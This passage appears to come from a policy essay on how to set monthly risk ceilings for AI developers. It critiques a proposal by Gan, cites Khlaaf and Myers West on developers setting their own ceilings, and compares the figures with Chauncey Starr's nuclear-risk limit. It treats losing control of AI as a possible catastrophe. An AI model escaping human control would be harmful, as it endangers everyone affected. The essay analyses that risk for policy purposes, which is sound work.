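Gan sets his ceiling at the level where a developer that slowed down just enough to obey would use exactly the 12 months available, rather than basing it on a view about how much risk people should accept. This gives about 1.6% a month for each company, close to the AI Futures Project's example of 1%.

With this method, the ceiling rises with the danger of AI, so people would have to accept more risk simply because the technology was more dangerous. If the risk at full speed were 5% instead of 75%, the ceiling for all three companies would be about 0.2% a month instead of almost 5%.

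Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken over decisions that belong to the public. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the study of nuclear risk. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate risks and elected governments should decide which are acceptable. A developer that sets its own risk ceiling does both jobs, and it profits from setting the ceiling higher.

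Starr suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death per 10,000 people a year, roughly the risk people normally accept in daily life. A ceiling of 1% a month for each of three companies allows about a 30% chance of catastrophe in a year. If losing control of AI killed everyone, each person's risk of death that year would be about 3,000 times Starr's limit.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because refusing to license a reactor removes its risk, while a government that stops its own AI developers may still face the risk from a foreign developer. That is a reason to seek an agreement with the rival country. If both countries slowed down, the 12-month deadline would no longer apply, and each could set a much lower ceiling.
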